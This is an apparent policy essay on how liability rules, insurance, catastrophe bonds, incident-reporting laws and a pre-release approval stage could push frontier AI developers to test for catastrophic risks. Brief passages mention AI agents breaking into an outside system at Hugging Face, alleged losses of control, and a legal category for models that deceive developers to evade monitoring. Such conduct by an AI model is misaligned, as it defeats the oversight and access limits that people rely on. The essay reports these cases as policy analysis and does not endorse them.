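Insurers prefer losses that are random, limited in size and possible to estimate. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) uses six criteria of this kind, adapted from a 1982 list. Everyday AI failures can meet these criteria, but a catastrophe fits them poorly because insurers have no past claims to base a premium on and no clear upper limit on the loss. Many customers may also use the same model, so one flaw could produce thousands of claims at once.

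In late 2025, several American insurers, including W. R. Berkley, sought regulators' permission to exclude AI claims from some business policies. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for much of the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Older policies that don't mention AI may still cover AI claims by accident, which insurers call silent exposure. Insurers probably haven't charged for this risk, so the accidental cover gives nobody a reason to test AI systems.

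Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could leave the people it protects worse off if it makes insuring them much more expensive and improves safety only a little. This is a reason to limit compulsory insurance to the models that could do the most damage.

Investors might provide some of the money that insurers won't. *AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026) proposes a version of the catastrophe bonds that insurers use for hurricanes. Investors in a catastrophe bond receive high interest, but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. A developer with a riskier or less predictable model would have to offer a higher rate. If $22.5 billion of such bonds paid extra interest equal to the risk of disaster, the test would save the developer $0.36 billion in interest, just enough to cover the difference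 between the test's $0.64 billion value and its $1 billion cost.

Papyshev and colleagues designed the bonds for the failures of present-day AI, not for existential threats. Investors would have to judge the risk from the same evidence as insurers, most of it produced by the developer.

### What happened when Texas required bonds

Companies that drill for oil and gas are supposed to plug their wells when they finish. In Texas, many small companies went bankrupt instead, leaving the state to deal with "orphan" wells, which can contaminate groundwater. A law passed in June 2001 required every company to provide financial security, usually a bond in which an insurer or bank promises to pay the state if the company doesn't. Under the Texas Legislature's *Texas Statutes* (1991), a company could cover all its wells with a single bond of $25,000, $50,000 or $250,000, depending on how many wells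 it had.

These sums were large for many companies, since two fifths of Texas producers earned less than about $86,000 a year. Bond prices depended on a company's finances and safety record, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), so careful companies could get better terms.

Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, measured the effects of the bond requirement by using its staggered start. From March 2002, each company had to comply when it next renewed its yearly licence. The regulator had assigned the renewal months, so companies could not choose when to comply. Boomhower compared the output of companies that already needed bonds with the output, in the same month, of companies that did not yet need them. For other results, he compared the years before and after the change and checked them against Louisiana.

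Boomhower's online appendix gives these results:

- The share of companies leaving the industry rose by 5 to 7 percentage points in the year the rule came in, from about 10%. Among the smallest fifth, 28% left, compared with about 17% the year before. Among the largest fifth, the figure stayed at 7%.
- Output from the smallest 80% of companies fell by about 5%.
- Companies that left the industry abandoned 65% fewer wells for each site they had operated.
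- Violations of water protection rules fell by 25%.
- Blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes uncontrollably from a well, fell by 69%, or by 51% when compared with Louisiana.

This is strong evidence that making companies financially responsible can reduce harm. The blowout figures are less certain than the rest because they rely on statewide totals that Boomhower could not reliably match to individual companies.

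Part of the improvement came because some of the worst companies closed and larger ones with better records took over most of the lost production. Frontier AI has only a few developers, so a rule for it would have to work mainly by changing how those developers behave. Large drillers hardly changed their behaviour, but they could already pay for the damage they might do. In that respect, a developer with $40 billion that could cause $500 billion of harm is more like a small driller.

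Texas also shows how such a rule can weaken over time. The state last revised its bond amounts in 1991, according to McFarland, a Texas oil and gas lawyer. A company with 1,000 wells needed only $250 of security for each. Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026) reports that Texas now has a record backlog of more than 11,000 orphan wells. An AI law should therefore tie the required cover to the harm a model could do and require regular updates to the amount.

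Companies may also try to shield their assets from liability. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman) examines whether wells pass to poorly funded companies that can avoid paying to clean them up. An AI developer could similarly put a dangerous model in a subsidiary with few assets. A law can prevent this by making the parent company liable too.

Regulators also have a reason to want the money in advance. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Too Liable To Regulate* (2026) describes regulators who avoid enforcing clean-up rules against indebted mining and gas companies, apparently because a bankruptcy would leave taxpayers with the bill. An AI regulator could have a similar reason not to fine a developer if the fine might bankrupt the company before its victims collected anything.

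### Nuclear power and shared liability

The United States has dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power since 1957. Under the Price-Anderson Act, ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of damage from an accident. The nuclear industry jointly covers about the next $13 billion, and the government backs the rest, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which proposes a comparable scheme for AI. The arrangement gave insurers the confidence to enter the market and has earned the government a modest profit.

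Copying the Act exactly would weaken AI developers' incentives. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains that the Act limits the industry's liability to the insurance available. If a limit of $13.5 billion replaced ordinary liability in the worked example, the test would be worth at most about $0.22 billion to the developer, a third of its current value. European nuclear schemes are smaller. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) reports that the Paris Convention, an international treaty, requires at least €1.5 billion of cover from private, national and international sources combined.

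Nuclear operators also need a licence and undergo regular inspections, so we can't tell from their safety record what insurance alone would have achieved. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, regards the nuclear scheme as a success and expects insurers to help set safety standards for AI, but doesn't think insurers can replace regulation.

A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make frontier developers jointly liable for any catastrophic damages that the responsible developer could not pay. If five developers had $40 billion each, victims could collect $200 billion instead of $40 billion. This joint layer of liability is the most useful part to copy, because it gives each developer a reason to care whether the others are safe.

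However, the developer that caused the disaster would still lose only its own $40 billion, and its careful rivals would pay the other $160 billion. Joint liability therefore improves testing only if developers can inspect one another or agree on binding standards. Competition law may make such agreements difficult, and developers won't want to show their models to rivals.

### The state as insurer of last resort

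Governments usually help after a major disaster, whether or not they have promised to. Companies that expect this help have less reason to be careful or buy insurance, a problem economists call charity hazard. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025), charity hazard can arise in AI only if the disaster is large enough to force an emergency response and the industry seems too important to the economy or national security to be allowed to fail. Both conditions are plausible for frontier developers.

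Trout would have the government charge for this protection in advance. Every developer whose model used more than a certain amount of computing power would have to join a state insurance programme and pay a fee for each training run. Officials would estimate how much harm various disasters would do, and experts, including the developers, would estimate in a yearly survey how likely each disaster was.

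The survey would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert answers a question and also predicts how the others will answer. Experts earn more money for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. If most of the others answer honestly, an expert can expect to earn the most by being honest too.

Developers would still be tempted to understate the risk to keep their fees low. One of Trout's solutions is to ignore a developer's own answers when setting its fee. The developer might then exaggerate the risk to raise its rivals' fees, so Trout also proposes having independent experts heavily outnumber developers and fining anyone who colludes.

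The fees would pay for safety research, which developers tend to neglect because rivals can copy the results. Developers would choose which projects to support, and the government would add more money to projects with many contributors. Under the usual formula, the government would add nothing to a project that receives $4 million from one developer, but would add $12 million to one that receives $1 million from each of four developers.

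This scheme avoids several weaknesses of near-miss damages. The developer pays before any accident, no victim has to sue, and the fee is based on the experts' estimate of the risk, even if the developer is more optimistic. Because the fee affects the developer's decision beforehand, it would work even if a disaster destroyed the government and no victims could be compensated.

The fee's effect on testing depends on how the government sets it. Trout criticises the fees for nuclear plants, which depended only on a plant's maximum power and so gave operators no reason to run it more safely. Trout recommends linking the AI fee to computing power, adjusted for the efficiency of the training method. A fee based only on that measure would have the same defect, because a developer would pay as much for a tested model as for an untested one.

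The government could correct this with a refund. In the worked example, the fee for the unpaid $460 billion would be $9.2 billion before the test and $1.84 billion after it. A developer that could recover the $7.36 billion difference would spend $1 billion on the test, as long as officials could tell whether it had done the test properly.

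## Keeping developers from avoiding bad news

A developer may avoid testing its model, even if testing would earn it a refund or a lower premium, because a bad result can be used against it. A victim's lawyer can obtain the test records, which can persuade a jury to add punitive damages because the developer released a model it knew to be dangerous. A bad result can also give a regulator grounds to block the release.

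### When ignorance pays

A developer can ignore bad news, so finding a danger leaves it worse off only if a court, regulator, insurer or customer would treat it worse for knowing. Anyone writing a rule should therefore compare what would happen under it to a developer that found a danger and to one that never looked.

Suppose the developer with $40 billion has a model it can't fix, which has a 2% risk of causing the $500 billion disaster and would earn the developer $2 billion if released. A free test is equally likely to show that the risk is really 4% or that there is none. The law blocks release if the developer knows of a risk above 3%, but allows the release of untested models.

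Without the test, the developer expects to gain $1.2 billion ($2 billion minus 2% of $40 billion). With the test, it gains $2 billion half the time and nothing otherwise, or $1 billion on average. So it turns down a free test that would be worth $9 billion to society. If the law also blocked untested models, the developer would earn nothing without the test and would pay up to $1 billion for it. Approval regulation therefore has an important advantage over a ban on releasing models that the developer knows to be dangerous.

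### How the liability standard changes the value of a test

Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, studied whether the threat of lawsuits gets companies to find out how dangerous their activities are. According to Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, he found that strict liability leads companies to gather the right amount of information and take the right amount of care. Under negligence, the result depends on the details of the rule.

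In an invented example, an accident with a new model would do either $100 million or $4.9 billion of harm, with equal probability. A developer that spends x million dollars on care has an accident with probability 1/(1 + x). If it doesn't know which kind of model it has, it should plan for the average harm of $2.5 billion and spend $49 million. If it finds out by testing, it should spend $9 million on the safer kind and $69 million on the more dangerous kind.

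| Rule | Developer's expected cost without the test | With the test | What the test is worth to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $99 million | $79 million | $20 million |
| Negligence, judged by what the developer knew | $49 million | $39 million | $10 million |
| Negligence, judged by the true danger | $69 million | $39 million | $30 million |
| Negligence, where skipping a worthwhile test is careless | $99 million | $39 million | $60 million |

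A strictly liable developer pays for both care and harm, as society does, so it values the test at $20 million, the same as society does. Under negligence, a developer that takes the required care pays only for that care. If the court asks only what was reasonable given what the developer knew, the test saves the developer $10 million, so the developer skips some tests that are worth running.

If the court bases its decision on the true danger, a developer that skips the test has to spend $69 million to be sure of avoiding liability. The test is then worth more to the developer than to society. Bajtelsmit and Thistle report that Louis Kaplow and Shavell also found that negligence can encourage too much information-gathering.

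The last rule works best. The court holds a developer liable for skipping a test only if the test would have cost less than its $20 million social value. Otherwise, it judges the developer by what the developer knew. The developer then runs the tests that benefit society and skips the rest. But the court has to know what the test would have cost and what it would have revealed.

These results assume that the developer can pay for the harm, that victims can prove their case, and that the developer has no insurance and cares only about its average cost. Bajtelsmit and Thistle drop the last two assumptions and find that a cautious company with insurance may turn down even free information. In the example, an untested developer with full insurance pays $49 million for care and a $50 million premium, so it knows it will spend $99 million. If it tests before buying insurance, it will spend either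 $19 million or $139 million. Testing first lowers the average cost, but some companies would rather avoid the gamble. This probably matters more for a small developer that could go bankrupt from the larger bill than for one with many shareholders. An insurer can avoid the problem by refusing to cover untested models.

### Records that help the victim

The law professor Wendy Wagner thinks Shavell's result for strict liability rests on a mistake about evidence. *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner 1997) considers people who develop cancer decades after exposure to a chemical. To sue, they need research showing that the chemical can cause their illness. Often only the manufacturer can do this research, so a manufacturer that does none usually escapes liability. Wagner calls this "immunity for ignorance".

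She also describes a "penalty for knowledge", in which a manufacturer that tests may produce the evidence its victims lacked. Some courts excuse a company that did the best testing available at the time, but others don't, and victims can often choose where to sue. A company whose testing falls slightly short can lose the protection and have its own results used against it.

Suppose, in the worked example, that the developer could pay the full $500 billion, but victims of an untested model would have only a 20% chance of tracing the harm and winning. The developer then expects to pay $2 billion in damages if it skips the $1 billion test. The test cuts the risk of disaster from 2% to 0.4%. If victims' chance of winning stays at 20%, expected damages fall to $0.4 billion, for a total of $1.4 billion with the test, so the developer tests. But if the test records raise that chance to 90%, expected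 damages are $1.8 billion and the total is $2.8 billion, so the developer is better off not testing. Testing saves the developer money only if victims' chance of winning after the test is below 50%.

Wagner (2004) argues that laws reward silence when they don't require companies to assess the harm they may do, but regulate those that assess it anyway. Chemical companies, for example, had to report bad findings to the US Environmental Protection Agency, which could respond by demanding more tests or restricting the product. A company with nothing to report usually avoided this attention. Only about 17% of the notices that companies filed for new chemicals contained any safety information on long-term effects. When Wagner wrote, over 80% of the chemicals on the market had no toxicity research at all. This shows how little manufacturers tested, but not how much of the neglect was due to liability,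 since Wagner also blames markets and weak regulation.

Government laboratories did not fill the gap. By 1987, they had tested only 308 of the 594 substances that agencies had nominated for cancer tests on animals, and each study took about six to eight years.

Wagner limits her argument to hidden harms with many possible causes. A victim who falls ill immediately, or gets a rare disease with one known cause, needs much less research from the manufacturer. The Hugging Face break-in was similarly easy to trace. A pathogen made with a model's help would be much harder to trace, so it would be more like a toxic chemical.

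Outsiders can also test an AI model once it is on sale, so staying ignorant of its dangers is riskier for the developer. But tests for weapons risks need rare expertise, and outsiders cannot test an unreleased model without the developer's permission.

### Why a duty to publish can reduce testing

A law can require developers to publish what they find. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) shows that such a requirement helps customers but can also reduce testing, because a company can no longer withhold a bad result.

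Suppose 100 companies sell different products that cost nothing to make, and each product is equally likely to do its buyer no harm or $8 of harm. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, a company whose customers expect h dollars of harm might earn (10 − h)²/4 million dollars. It would earn $25 million if customers know the product is harmless and $1 million if they know it is harmful. If nobody knows, customers expect $4 of harm and the company earns $9 million.

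When companies must publish, a test gives them an even chance of earning $25 million or $1 million. The average is $13 million, so the test is worth $4 million.

Now suppose companies may withhold their test results, and 40 of them test. Twenty get good results and advertise them, while the other 20 say nothing. Customers cannot tell these 20 from the 60 that never tested, so they expect $5 of harm from every silent company, and each silent company earns $6.25 million. A company that tests now has an even chance of earning $25 million or $6.25 million. Before the cost of the test, that is worth about $9.4 million more on average than staying untested. A company would therefore pay for a $6 million test only if it could hide a bad result.

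Either requiring companies to publish test results or letting them keep quiet can be better for society. Companies that may keep quiet test more, so customers hear more good news but never hear bad news. Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple rule for which effect is larger. They show that when demand is a straight line, as here, a test is worth exactly half as much to a company that must publish the result as it is to society.

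The result holds when companies owe no damages, or when they avoid liability by taking the care that a negligence rule requires. Under strict liability, customers know they will receive compensation, so published results don't affect sales and the duty to publish makes no difference. The result also assumes that the government cannot control how much companies test. If it could control testing perfectly, a duty to publish would be better, because companies could not respond by testing less.

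In this model, the customers are also the people who get hurt. But a business that buys an AI for coding may not care much that the AI could help a stranger make a pathogen, so the developer might lose few sales by publishing that finding. For catastrophic dangers, the developer has more to fear from a regulator that reads the results than from its customers.

State laws in the US come close to the combination that discourages testing. California, New York and Illinois require large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risks, and to publish summaries of those assessments when they release a new model. This partly obliges developers to test, but they write their own frameworks and can promise less testing.

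### Making ignorance expensive

A duty to test removes the advantage developers gain by not looking for dangers, but someone has to specify the tests. Polinsky and Shavell note that American bicycle makers must test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one, and that mattress makers must test for fire resistance but not for toxic smoke. A fixed list of AI tests would have similar gaps and soon be out of date. It would also make developers of harmless models pay for tests they don't need. A better duty would combine a short list of tests with a general requirement to investigate any serious danger the developer has reason to suspect, although inspectors would find the general requirement harder to enforce.

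If a developer skipped a test that a reasonable company would have run, courts could instead presume that its model caused the harm unless the developer proved otherwise. In the example where test records raise victims' chance of winning to 90%, the developer will test if victims of an untested model win more than 28% of the time. The presumption could raise their chance above that level without an official list of tests.

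The drawback is that judges would decide with hindsight which tests were reasonable. Developers might run useless tests to protect themselves, and some would pay for harm their models didn't cause. The presumption also can't solve the problem of limited funds, since the developer with $40 billion would skip the test even if it were certain to lose in court.

Punitive damages need a similar adjustment. If a jury can award them only against a developer that knew of the danger, they give developers another reason not to test. American criminal law already treats people who deliberately avoid confirming a strong suspicion as if they knew the truth. Courts could apply the same principle to developers, though a suspicion that nobody wrote down is hard to prove.

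### Protecting developers that look

The opposite approach is to reduce the legal risk of knowing about dangers. A law could keep records of candid internal tests out of court, much as American courts generally don't let victims use repairs made after an accident to prove negligence. If this brought the victims' chance of winning back down to 20%, the developer in the example would run the test.

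However, shielding safety audits from use in lawsuits would deprive victims of some of their best evidence, and a company could hide ordinary documents by calling them part of an audit. The protection should therefore cover the testers' opinions and analysis, but not the facts of what the model did. It should also apply only if the developer reports a serious danger to the authorities and then fixes the model or holds it back. Even with these limits, it is a weaker remedy than holding developers liable for failing to look for dangers, which encourages testing without taking evidence away from victims.

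A regulator can also offer lower fines to developers that report their own violations. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) finds that this saves enforcement costs, because officials don't have to detect violations that companies report. Companies that report also face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one. If a developer that keeps quiet has a one in four chance of being caught and fined $1 million, its expected fine is $250,000. It will report if the fine for doing so is slightly lower, and the violation will still cost it almost as much as before. A full pardon would encourage more reports but would remove the fine as a reason to obey the law.

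Developers gain less from not looking for dangers when outsiders also test their models, because the outsiders may find what the developers avoided. But people who try to bypass a model's safeguards usually break its terms of use, so they risk losing their accounts or being sued. A safe harbour would protect these testers if they acted in good faith, avoided harming anyone and gave the developer time to fix a flaw before publishing it. The developer should not choose who qualifies, because corporations have escaped or postponed liability by controlling the research on their products, as *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner, 2024) describes.

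Some criminals would claim to be researchers, and developers would have to spend time sorting useful reports from worthless ones. Testing whether a model will help with biological weapons may also be too dangerous to open to everyone. The safe harbour could cover such tests only when a public body has vetted the tester.

### Concealment and whistleblowers

Penalties for concealment can discourage testing, because a developer that never tested has nothing to conceal. They work best alongside a duty to test. Bans on false statements have the same weakness, since a developer can truthfully say it has found no evidence of a danger it never investigated.

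Employees can expose this kind of avoidance, because they may know which tests their managers cancelled. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the Illinois law protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. An employee who reported a cancelled test would probably be protected if the developer's published framework had promised that test. If the framework was vague, the employee might have to show a specific danger without the test that would have revealed it.

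California has similar protections. New York's original law protected contractors and corporate officers as well as employees, but the state removed those protections in March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*. The state's general whistleblower law still applies. In California and Illinois, large developers must also let employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. Illinois requires developers to update the employee monthly and to tell their officers and directors about the reports every quarter, except any officer or director a report implicates.

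These rules cost little compared with a $1 billion test, but some reports will be mistaken, and some may leak trade secrets or dangerous technical details. Managers may also respond by showing test results to fewer people, which would make any flaws harder to fix. Protecting all staff and contractors would make it harder to keep bad news within a small, loyal group.

### Reporting duties in four jurisdictions

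| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline in the AI Act |
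| False statements | Banned, with a good-faith exception | Civil penalties | Civil penalties | Fines for misleading answers to official requests |
| Whistleblowers | Specific protection for AI safety staff | General employment law only | Specific protection for AI safety staff | Confidential reporting channel and general EU protection |

The shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois matter if officials can still limit the damage, for example by warning other companies that an AI agent may attack them. But the 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A developer that barely monitors its models may never learn enough to start the 72 hours.

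The states also require large developers to send officials summaries, usually every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. A developer can therefore report less by assessing less. Both duties would work better if the law also required a minimum level of monitoring and assessment.

New York exempts incident reports from public disclosure, so developers have less to lose by reporting honestly. A victim's lawyer may still be able to obtain the developer's own records in a lawsuit.

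### What the rules would have done about Hugging Face

Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped lead its work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's July break-in from "a company blog post". *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that he urged the EU's AI Office to use its powers more actively.

The complaint does not show that OpenAI missed a deadline. The AI Act already required developers of the riskiest models to report serious incidents, but the Commission could not enforce that duty until 2 August. It is also unclear whether the duty covered a model that OpenAI had not yet put on the European market. The EU's voluntary code, which OpenAI has signed, allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

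The American state laws might not have required a report either. As Morrison Foerster sets out the Illinois definition, which closely follows California's, a "critical safety incident" includes four kinds of event:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury
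- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the laws define a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The best argument for a duty to report is therefore the last item, which covers deception. It applies only if the agents deceived OpenAI, rather than escaping unnoticed, and it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI could dispute all these points while the reporting deadline passed.

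Only California's law was in force. If the incident had qualified, OpenAI would have had 15 days to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but no duty under that law to tell anyone in Europe.

A better rule would require a report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to an outside system, even if no one is hurt. Regulators would learn about near misses. They would also receive some trivial reports, but an agency could easily read a short report on each of the more than 80 losses of control that California alleges at OpenAI. The agency would need an agreement to pass urgent reports to its counterparts abroad to prevent the problem Benifei described.

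## Designing an approval stage before release

If an authority refuses to approve untested models, developers no longer have a reason to avoid finding out whether their models are dangerous. Whether the public is safer as a result depends on the terms of the approval.

### From a licensing proposal to the comparison with drugs

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues proposed a system that included licensing, safety standards that officials could update quickly, and a register that would let officials see what developers were building. Developers would repeat their risk assessments if important new information emerged after release.

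In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) compared proposals for approving AI models before release with the way the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines. They define approval regulation by two linked powers: the regulator makes a company test its product and uses the results to decide whether the company may go further. A drug company follows the FDA's rules for running a trial because the FDA won't approve the drug otherwise. The FDA usually wants more evidence before a launch than the company would, so the company tests more. Drug companies also earn most from their newest products, which gives even a rich company a reason to keep the FDA's trust. Frontier AI developers depend on new models in much the same way.

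The comparison with drug approval is weaker for the tests themselves. The FDA mostly knows which harms to look for, such as liver damage, and large trials let it estimate how often they occur. AI has no well-established indicators of catastrophic risk. Carpenter and Ezell consider this and the difficulty of enforcement the two greatest obstacles. They point out that red-teamers tend to study dangers people have already imagined. Financial stress tests before 2008 had the same weakness, because they did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

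Carpenter and Ezell don't think these obstacles are permanent. An American law of 1906 let officials inspect drugs and remove them from sale, but not block them beforehand. The United States began requiring review before sale in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness in 1962. AI regulation could also start with reporting and become stricter as tests improve. However, they acknowledge that this gradual approach could fail if the first serious lesson is a catastrophe that is hard to recover from. It therefore seems better to create the approval stage while the tests are still poor and raise the standard later.

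### Who runs the tests

Drug companies run their own trials, but they would find it hard to hide one because they need official permission to study a new drug in people, and hospitals and outside statisticians take part. An AI developer, however, can run many tests on its own computers without anyone else knowing.

A developer that can choose which results to submit could repeat a test until it got the result it wanted. If a test misses a flaw 20% of the time, and a developer runs five independent versions and submits only the best result, a flawed model has a 67% chance of passing. The approval authority should make developers register each test in advance and submit every result.

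Alternatively, the government could do the testing. A bill that Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced in July 2026 would make developers give the National Security Agency a model's weights at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). Rozen (2026) reports in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wants experts at the national laboratories to test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or weapons.

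Government scientists can use secret information about attackers. But every copy of the weights is another that someone could steal, and the government would need staff with rare skills. Carpenter and Ezell note that US agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners. An AI authority would need far fewer people, but it would have to compete for them with the companies it regulates.

Five senators introduced a bill in 2024 that offered a compromise. An office in the Commerce Department would write a "take-home test" for developers to run themselves, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Hassan's office. This would be cheap, but a developer that has the questions can train its model to pass, so the office would need to withhold some questions and test models on those itself.

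The heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a plan that includes independent testing, though they disagree about the US government's role (Constantin, 2026, *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*). It would be reasonable for the developer to do the long and expensive testing, outside testers to repeat part of it, and government scientists to run any tests that require secret information.

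### What the developer has to prove

Since no developer can prove that a frontier model is safe, the law has to state how much risk may remain. In the worked example, society gains from the $2 billion release only if the risk is below 0.4%.

Suppose again that a new model has a 2% chance of a flaw, nobody can fix the flaw, and the test finds it 80% of the time. Real tests also raise false alarms, so suppose that 10% of sound models fail the test. Out of 10,000 models, 200 have the flaw. The test catches 160 of these and misses 40. It also fails 980 of the 9,800 sound models and passes the other 8,820.

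After an alarm, the risk is 160 in 1,140, or 14%. After a clean result, it is 40 in 8,860, or 0.45%, which is still above the threshold. On these numbers, the authority should refuse even a model that passes. If the test found 95% of flaws, a clean result would lower the risk to 0.11%, and the authority could approve the model.

| Policy | Average result for society per model, before paying for tests |
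|---|---|
| Release every model untested | Loses $8 billion |
| Release models that pass the 80% test | Loses $0.23 billion |
| Release nothing | Zero |
| Release models that pass the 95% test | Gains $1.27 billion |

False alarms matter much less than missed flaws. Each of the 980 sound models that fail would have been worth $2 billion, a loss of about $0.2 billion per model tested. Correct alarms prevent $8 billion of expected harm per model tested. An authority choosing between two tests should accept up to five more percentage points of false alarms for one more point of detection.

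These results are sensitive to the starting assumptions. If a release were worth $10 billion to everyone, the threshold would be 2%, and passing the 80% test would be enough. False alarms would then cost about $1 billion per model, still far less than the harm avoided. *The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) contains a definition that also ties acceptable risk mitigation to a model's anticipated benefits. Such a rule would give developers a reason to exaggerate those benefits.

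Developers would also argue about how high the risk was before testing. If it were 1.7% rather than 2%, a clean result from the 80% test would bring the risk below 0.4%. Nobody can tell 1.7% from 2% for a disaster that has never happened. The authority should therefore set the pre-test risk in advance for a whole class of models, perhaps using a survey of independent experts like the one Trout proposes for insurance fees. Developers would then have to argue about the evidence for their own model.

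No one knows what share of catastrophic flaws today's tests would find. In the example, the test has to find just over 82% of them before a clean result justifies release. An authority could estimate that share by planting flaws in some models and counting how many the testers find, although planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones.

Lawmakers also need to avoid the usual civil standard of proof, "more likely than not". Under that standard, a government that had to prove a catastrophic flaw would lose even after an alarm, because the model would still be 86% likely to be sound. Shifting the burden to the developer wouldn't fix this, because the developer would win without running any test. The law should instead let the authority refuse a model whenever the remaining risk exceeds a stated level or the developer hasn't supplied the evidence needed to estimate that risk.

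### How long the review lasts

The FDA aims to decide on a standard new drug within ten months of accepting the application. An AI model may be out of date by then. American proposals for AI would allow much less time, from 21 days in Warner's July bill to 45 days in a bill the Senate considered in September.

Suppose the benefits of the $2 billion release arrive evenly over a year, after which something better replaces the model. A 21-day wait costs about $0.12 billion, a 45-day wait $0.25 billion and a ten-month wait $1.67 billion. If the 95% test costs $1 billion, testing every model and releasing those that pass leaves society $0.27 billion better off per model than releasing nothing. A review longer than about 55 days would erase that gain. Slow review is therefore a serious objection to an approval stage, although even a ten-month review would be far better than releasing every model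 untested.

Much of the delay from an approval stage is avoidable. If officials get access to the model during training and receive test results as they arrive, they can do most of their work while the developer is still running its own tests. Approval then delays release only by the extra time officials need after the developer is otherwise ready. Uplift trials with human participants are the hardest to fit into a few weeks, so developers would need to start them early on a version close to the final one.

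### What happens if time runs out

Under the American drug law of 1938, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying to the FDA unless the agency objected. In 1960, a company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. By the end of 1961, it was clear that the drug had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies elsewhere. In 1962, Congress replaced automatic approval with a requirement that the FDA actively approve each drug.

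In the worked example, treating silence as a refusal also costs society less. Automatically releasing an untested model with a 2% risk costs $8 billion on average, while waiting another 30 days costs $0.16 billion.

Officials who can block a release by not deciding have little reason to hurry, but a strict deadline can make them careless. In 2008, Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs the FDA approved just before its deadlines went on to have more safety problems, though the agency disputed the data. A milder rule would make the authority refund its fee and publish its reasons when it misses a deadline, and would let the developer ask a court to order a decision. If the early results were good enough, the developer could meanwhile offer the model to a small group of vetted customers, much as Anthropic did with Mythos.

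### Limits, conditions and withdrawal

The authority can also approve a model for some uses and not others. It could let a developer offer the model through its own website but not publish the weights, or restrict the most dangerous abilities to identified customers. Such conditions can decide a close case. After a clean result from the 80% test, the risk is 0.45%, so a condition that cut it by an eighth would bring it below 0.4%.

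Conditions that developers only have to meet after approval are less reliable. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. An AI authority could avoid this by giving each approval an expiry date, perhaps six months away, and renewing it only if the developer had done the promised work.

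The approval should also specify which changes to the model require a new review. Warner's July bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) covers any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at dangerous tasks. Under that wording, testers would have good reason to try modifying the model before release.

Officials must be able to suspend a model within hours if, for example, someone is using it to attack a power grid. Before withdrawing a model permanently, they can take longer and hear the developer's case.

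### Who hears an appeal

Developers need some protection against arbitrary decisions. In August 2026, Senator Warner and four other Democratic senators complained about the Trump administration's "unpredictable oversight" of new models and its opaque standards for judging national security risk, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Senator Warner's office, 2026). A developer can't appeal effectively if it doesn't know what standard its model failed.

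Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, wants a role for "independent judges", according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Judges are harder to pressure than officials the president can fire, but few could assess a biology experiment. Congress could let courts check whether the authority followed its own rules and had reasonable evidence for its decision, without repeating the risk assessment. The model should stay off the market during the appeal, and the court should have to rule quickly, perhaps within 30 days.

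The effect of court delays also depends on who has to bring the case. If the authority can refuse a model and the developer has to appeal, the model stays off the market while the court decides. If the government has to sue to stop a release, a dangerous model may be released before the court rules.

### Constitutional limits in the United States

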